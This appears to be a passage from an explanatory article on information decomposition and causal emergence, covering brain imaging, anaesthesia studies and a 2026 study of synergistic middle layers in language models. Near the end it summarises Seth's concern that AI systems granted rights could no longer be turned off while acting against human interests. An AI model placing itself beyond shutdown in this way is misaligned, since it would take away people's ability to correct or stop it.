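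Other researchers have proposed alternatives. Varley (2023), in *Decomposing past and future*, introduced a redundancy function for ΦID based on the possibilities that an observation rules out. He also pointed out that in PID the arrangement of the atoms follows from the properties of redundancy, whereas Mediano and colleagues impose it in ΦID. *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (2026) uses no redundancy function and derives the atoms from a geometric definition of synergy. This avoids the disputed choice of a redundancy function, but researchers would still have to agree on the definition of synergy.

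### Causal emergence

People often describe emergence as a whole being more than the sum of its parts. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) gave this idea a mathematical definition. The definition applies to large-scale features of a system, such as the centre of a flock of birds, that are "supervenient", meaning they depend only on the present state of the parts, apart from any random noise. If you know the state of every part, knowing the feature as well doesn't help you predict the future.

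A supervenient feature V is causally emergent if it has unique information about the system's future that no single part has:

Un(Vₜ; Xₜ₊τ | Xₜ) > 0

The definition compares a feature with each part separately, so a feature can depend entirely on the parts and still predict something that no single part predicts. In the parity-preserving system, you need both bits to know whether they match. Whether they match now predicts whether they will match next, so matching is an emergent feature. Stricter versions compare the feature with pairs of parts or larger groups.

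Rosas and colleagues proved that a system can have an emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future. In principle, you can therefore test a system for emergence without knowing what the emergent feature is. ΦID also separates two forms of emergence. In downward causation, the feature predicts the future of individual parts, as in the downward XOR. In causal decoupling, it predicts a future feature of the whole that no individual part reveals, as in the parity-preserving system.

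One objection is that the result depends on how the system is divided into parts. The parity-preserving system could also be described with one variable for whether the bits match and another for the value of the first bit. The matching variable would then be a single part that predicts its own future, and the emergence would disappear. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, replied that a theory about wholes and parts should give different results when the parts change. This is reasonable, but the dependence on the choice of parts makes some brain recordings harder to interpret, because each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of sources.

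The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses "causal emergence" differently, to mean that a coarse description of a system has stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, found this effect across more than a dozen measures of causation. Rosas and colleagues objected that Hoel's original method gives equal weight to every possible state, including states the system may never reach. The two accounts are compatible in some cases. Varley and Hoel (2022), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, showed that the synergistic part of a network's information can increase in a coarser description.

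### A practical test

The definition is hard to apply to large systems, so Rosas and colleagues also devised a simpler test:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊τ) − Σⱼ I(Xʲₜ; Vₜ₊τ)

The first term is the information the feature carries about its own future. The sum adds the information each part carries about that future. Ψ needs no redundancy function, and the calculation grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

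If Ψ is positive, the feature is emergent. The sum includes everything that any single part can predict about the feature's future at least once, so no single part has the information that remains after the subtraction.

A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the subtracted sum can count the same information many times. Suppose ten elements all hold the same unchanging bit, and each also has a private random bit. The private bits change at every step, but their parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) stays the same. Let the feature consist of the shared bit and the parity. The feature carries 2 bits about its own future, and each element carries 1 bit about that future, the shared bit. Ψ is therefore 2 − 10 = −8, although the parity is emergent.

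The team applied the test to recordings from a macaque that was reaching for objects. The data came from 64 electrodes on the surface of its left hemisphere and from a motion-capture system that tracked its right wrist. The team trained a decoder to estimate the wrist's position from the electrode signals, and used this estimate as the feature. The actual position was unsuitable because it also depended on brain activity that the electrodes missed.

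On data not used to train the decoder, Ψ was 1.275 over a gap of 8 milliseconds and stayed positive for gaps of up to about 0.2 seconds. The decoded movement therefore predicted its own future better than the electrodes' separate contributions did when added together. It carried very little information about the future of any single electrode, which suggests causal decoupling.

However, a positive Ψ can have a mundane explanation. The sum of many independent, slowly changing signals can also have a positive Ψ, because its past predicts it better than the separate signals do. As a control, the team shuffled the wrist positions in time and retrained the decoder. Ψ was significantly lower, so slow changes in the signals do not explain the whole result. The team called the analysis a proof of concept. It does not show whether the brain itself uses the signal that researchers extracted from it.

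### Correcting for shared information

Shared information is common in animal groups and brains, so Ψ often misses emergence there. If all n parts share some information, Ψ subtracts it n times instead of once. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026), on which Mediano is the last author, corrects Ψ in stages. The first correction adds the shared information back n − 1 times. In the example of the ten elements, this changes Ψ from −8 to −8 + 9 = 1, the one bit of parity. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller groups.

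The team tried the first correction on simulated flocks of ten birds and on six schools of ten real fish, using the centre of each group as the feature.

| Group | Original Ψ | After first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated birds that do not avoid one another | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds with moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Real fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction revealed emergence in the fish and in the tightest flock, where the original test had been inconclusive. But the correction requires a redundancy function, which Ψ was designed to avoid. The team used MMI, and if MMI overestimates the shared information, the correction adds back too much and could produce a false positive.

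In 2020, Ψ had been highest in flocks between order and disorder, as many researchers would expect, but with every correction applied, it was highest in the most rigid flock. Sas and colleagues called this unexpected and wanted to explore more settings before drawing a firm conclusion.

### Larger systems

A full decomposition quickly becomes impractical as a system grows. PID has 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. ΦID squares these numbers, so a system of four elements has 27,556 atoms. According to Riedl and Rosas, even a full PID is intractable for six or more sources. They list four alternatives:

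- calculate only the atoms of interest;
- use a coarser decomposition that grows in proportion to the number of sources;
- decompose small groups of elements and combine the results;
- use a single summary, such as the O-information.

Recent work also uses neural networks. *DIPHINE* (2026) uses diffusion models, a kind of network best known for generating images, to estimate the 16 atoms of ΦID, but still relies on MMI. Riedl and Rosas point to work that trains a network to find a feature with a high Ψ, so researchers don't have to choose one in advance.

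For large datasets, Mediano and his collaborators have mostly applied ΦID to pairs of elements and averaged the results. This is manageable even for the whole brain, but it misses any synergy that requires three or more elements. In a three-bit version of the parity-preserving system, for instance, an analysis of pairs would show no information passing from past to future.

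## Synergy in brains and language models

Luppi, Mediano and their colleagues calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of regions in the human brain to find where each matters most. In 2026, a team that included Luppi and Mediano applied the same method to language models, using parts of the network in place of brain regions.

### Synergy between brain regions

In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues analysed functional MRI scans of 100 people at rest. These scans track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The team divided the brain into 232 regions and calculated two of the 16 ΦID atoms for each of the 26,796 pairs of regions, using Syn→Syn to measure synergy and Red→Red to measure redundancy.

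They then ranked the regions by their total synergy with all the others, did the same for redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. Redundancy ranked higher in regions that control movement and in most visual regions. Synergy ranked higher in association areas, which combine information from many sources. Many of these areas belong to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or think about themselves, or to the executive control network, which is active in demanding tasks. The team called them the brain's synergistic core.

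Neuroscientists usually measure the link between two brain regions by how closely their activity correlates. Across pairs of regions, this measure rose with redundancy (average correlation 0.62) and fell with synergy (−0.29). Researchers who interpret strongly correlated activity as integration may therefore be measuring how much two regions duplicate each other.

The ranks are only relative, so a "redundant" region may still have more synergy than redundancy. Even within a single network, where redundancy is strongest, the average synergy between regions was about 28 times the average redundancy.

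The redundancy function probably accounts for part of this imbalance. The team used MMI, and when MMI overestimates redundancy in ΦID, it also inflates synergy. For example, if two bits never interact and each keeps its own value, each gives 1 bit of information about the pair's future, so MMI counts 1 bit as redundant. Solving the remaining equations gives a Syn→Syn value of 2 bits, which is all the information in the system, although nothing has combined the bits. A brain region could therefore look synergistic merely because its activity changes slowly.

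### Humans and other primates

Luppi and colleagues compared the human scans with 19 scans of 10 awake macaques. Synergy made up 93.7% of the information passing from past to future in humans and 90.1% in macaques, while redundancy made up about 1% in both. Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 4.94. This is very large for a gap of 3.6 percentage points because the scans varied little within each species. The gap remained when the team allowed for differences in scanning speed and when they included only people whose overall connectivity was within the macaques' range.

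The team also used published maps of how much each area of the cortex has expanded in humans relative to chimpanzees. Across 57 areas of the left hemisphere, the more synergistic areas had expanded more (a correlation of 0.40). Brain genes that changed unusually fast in human evolution were also more active in those areas (a correlation of 0.48).

In a control for slowly changing signals, the team scrambled each region's signal so that it kept its own rhythm but lost its relation to other regions. The two correlations fell to 0.09 and 0.01, which suggests that the map of synergy depends on how regions interact. But this control tested only the map, so slow signals could still contribute to the gap between humans and macaques.

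The evidence about synapses, the connections between neurons, was weaker. The strongest correlation between synergy and synapse density was 0.28, and randomly rearranged synergy values correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.32.

Rosas called the link between synergy and human intelligence speculation, according to Ralton's article *Study reveals how human brains have evolved to be smarter*. This is fair, because comparing living species cannot show that extra synergy made humans more intelligent.

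### Anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness

According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central set of brain regions, the workspace, integrates it and sends it back to the rest of the brain. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the synergistic core is this workspace.

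They divided its regions into "gateways", which have synergistic links with many networks, and "broadcasters", which have redundant links with many networks. Gateways were mostly in the default mode network, and broadcasters were mostly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, which workspace theorists had already identified as a major broadcaster. The names are an interpretation, however. The analysis measured the strength of the links but not their direction, so it doesn't show that information enters through gateways and leaves through broadcasters.

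The team then studied 15 volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, and 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness caused by severe brain injury. They calculated Φᴿ, the corrected measure of integrated information, for each pair of regions and looked for links that weakened in both groups and recovered when the volunteers woke. These links were mainly in the default mode network, and the workspace regions they connected were all gateways.

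Some other links became stronger, including some in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The decreases outweighed the increases and were more reliable, since the increases varied with the method of analysis.

With whole-minus-sum Φ, by contrast, the only changes common to both groups were increases. The team counted this in favour of Φᴿ. That argument is partly circular if researchers then use Φᴿ as evidence that integration falls when people lose consciousness. But the mathematical case for Φᴿ doesn't depend on these data.

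Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, including Mediano, tested the finding in other species in a larger study, *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026). They compared the average Φᴿ across the brain during wakefulness and anaesthesia.

| Species | Sample | Anaesthetic | Average Φᴿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 volunteers | Sevoflurane | Fell |
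| Macaque | 5 animals, scanned repeatedly | Sevoflurane, propofol or ketamine | Fell with each |
| Marmoset | 4 animals, 12 scans each per condition | Sevoflurane, propofol or isoflurane | Fell with each |
| Mouse | 10 awake, 19 anaesthetised | Halothane | Fell |
| Mouse | 10 awake, 14 anaesthetised | Medetomidine with isoflurane | No significant fall |

Anaesthetics also change breathing, heart rate and blood vessels, which could affect the scans. The team therefore examined macaques that researchers woke during continuous anaesthesia by electrically stimulating the central thalamus, deep in the brain. Φᴿ recovered while the animals were still receiving the drug, so these side effects are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

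### Small neural networks

In his 2022 interview talk, Mediano compared the brain results with work on artificial networks and suggested that redundancy gives a system reliable input and output, while synergy supports general-purpose cognition. The networks he had studied by then were small. In 2017, Tycho Tax, Mediano and Shanahan found that the representations in one kind of network shift from redundancy to synergy during training.

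Mediano was joint senior author of *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022). The team trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, some on the XOR gate, which requires both inputs, and others on a "copy" gate, which repeats the first input and ignores the second.

In some runs, the team randomly switched off neurons during training, a technique called dropout, which made the networks more redundant. When they permanently removed neurons after training, removing the most synergistic ones did more damage than removing the least synergistic ones, especially in the XOR networks, which remained fragile even with dropout. Copy networks trained with dropout could lose more than half of their neurons before their performance suffered. In further experiments, synergy increased as networks learned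 several tasks.

A later study, *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026), used simulated evolution to improve small recurrent networks. Emergence and predictive accuracy rose together, so the team speculated that evolution may have favoured emergence in human brains too.

### The language-model study

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues extended the search for a synergistic core to large language models. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their layers contain attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens. Some models also have "experts", sub-networks of which only a few are active for each token.

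The team measured synergy and redundancy in five steps:

1. They gave each model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to imagining how humans might adapt to living underwater.
2. The model generated 100 tokens in response. At each token, the team recorded the size of every head's output as a single number. For the DeepSeek model, they used experts instead of heads.
3. For every pair of heads or experts, they used ΦID to calculate Syn→Syn and Red→Red from one token to the next, and averaged the results across prompts.
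4. They averaged each unit's values over all its partners, ranked the units for synergy and for redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.
5. They averaged the resulting scores within each layer.

The middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite were the most synergistic, and the early and late layers were more redundant. The team likened the early and late layers to the brain's sensory and motor areas because early layers process the incoming tokens and late layers prepare the next one.

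The pattern develops during training. The team examined released copies of Pythia-1B from many stages of its training. The earliest copies showed no clear pattern, and the middle layers became synergistic gradually, so the network's design alone does not produce the pattern.

The team then switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' predictions for the next token more than switching off units in a random order. The team also added random noise to a quarter of the units and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic units and least when it affected the most redundant ones.

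In a final experiment, they trained only half of the attention heads in the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to try to improve it. They compared training the most synergistic half, the most redundant half and a random half, with five runs of each. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, training the synergistic half gave the best results on MATH. Hedges' g was about 1.4 against random heads and about 5.0 against redundant heads. With supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the results did not differ significantly between the three halves.

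The advantage over redundant heads is clear, but the one over random heads is less certain. With five runs per group, a rough 95% interval for the Hedges' g of 1.4 is about 0 to 2.8. Hedges' g also depends on how much the runs vary, so a large value does not necessarily mean a large gain in accuracy. For each reinforcement-learning run, the team reported the best of six checkpoints, which tends to raise the scores in all three groups.

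Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergy helped only with reinforcement learning because this method encourages models to generalise, whereas supervised training encourages them to memorise. But the reinforcement learning experiment used the MATH training problems, while the supervised one used a different dataset, OpenMathInstruct-2, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

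### A general principle of intelligence

The team concluded from the similarity between brains and language models that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence. The experiments support the narrower claim that this way of ranking heads and experts identifies parts that matter for a model's performance. It's less clear that these parts matter because they are synergistic. Most are in the middle layers, so the damage could come from disturbing those layers. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations.

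Several earlier studies found that models can lose middle layers with little effect. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest an explanation for the apparent conflict with their own results, which is that those studies may have used tasks that require little integration. Their mathematics results are consistent with this, but a direct test would compare easy and hard tasks in the same model.

The measurements also leave out much of what happens in a model. As Riedl and Rosas point out, the scores reflect only synergy between pairs. They are based on the size of each head's output, but two outputs of the same size can carry entirely different information. The team did not measure the multilayer perceptrons, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge.

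Slowly changing signals could also be a problem in the language-model study. According to Riedl and Rosas, it used MMI, so two heads that never interact could receive a high synergy score if the size of each head's output is predictable from its own past. The scrambling control from the brain study would show how much of the middle-layer pattern depends on interactions between heads.

The range of models is narrow for a claim about intelligence in general. The models are small by current standards, and the training experiment used only one, with 1.5 billion parameters. All of them, including the DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model, are transformers trained to predict text. Finding the same pattern in several of them is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in systems with different designs and training objectives.

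The resemblance to brains may arise simply because both systems take in signals at one end and produce them at the other. Processing close to the input or output may favour redundancy whether or not the system is intelligent. A network with the same number of layers, trained on a simple task, would be a useful comparison.

Another similarity between brains and language models may come partly from the measure. In both, the network of synergistic links has higher "global efficiency", meaning that strong links connect its parts by short routes, while the network of redundant links divides more clearly into separate groups. Luppi and colleagues attributed the high efficiency in brains to the strength of the synergistic links. If ΦID with MMI tends to give higher values for synergy than for redundancy, this difference in efficiency could therefore appear in many systems.

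The theory makes testable predictions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expect the brain's synergistic core to develop as children grow up. They also predict that disrupting it with brain stimulation would make it harder for people to apply a learned rule in a new situation, but would not affect their performance on the original task.

Riedl and Rosas, but not Mediano, go further and propose that increasingly capable systems, including groups of AI agents, face a general pressure to move from redundancy to synergy.

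### Machine consciousness

The language-model study does not claim that language models are conscious, and its results would be poor evidence that they are. Even a single XOR gate is fully synergistic. In the anaesthesia studies, researchers could compare the same brain with and without consciousness, but nobody has an equivalent comparison for a language model. Even for brains, Luppi and colleagues say they do not consider synergy or Φᴿ identical to consciousness or a direct cause of it.

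Neither version of IIT changes this. Weak IIT is only about brains, and a test of strong IIT would have to examine the chips that run the model, not the sizes of its attention outputs.

Mediano has no known public statement on AI consciousness, risk or governance.

Two of his collaborators have published differing views. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He considers it a bad idea to create AI that is conscious or even seems to be. People who believe that their AI companions have feelings may be easier to exploit, and if society gives AI systems rights, it may be unable to turn them off when they act against human interests.

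Shanahan is more open to describing some future AI systems as conscious. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to consider whether it could ever make sense to call agents built from language models conscious. He thinks the answer depends partly on how people come to live with and talk about such unfamiliar entities, rather than on a hidden inner fact.
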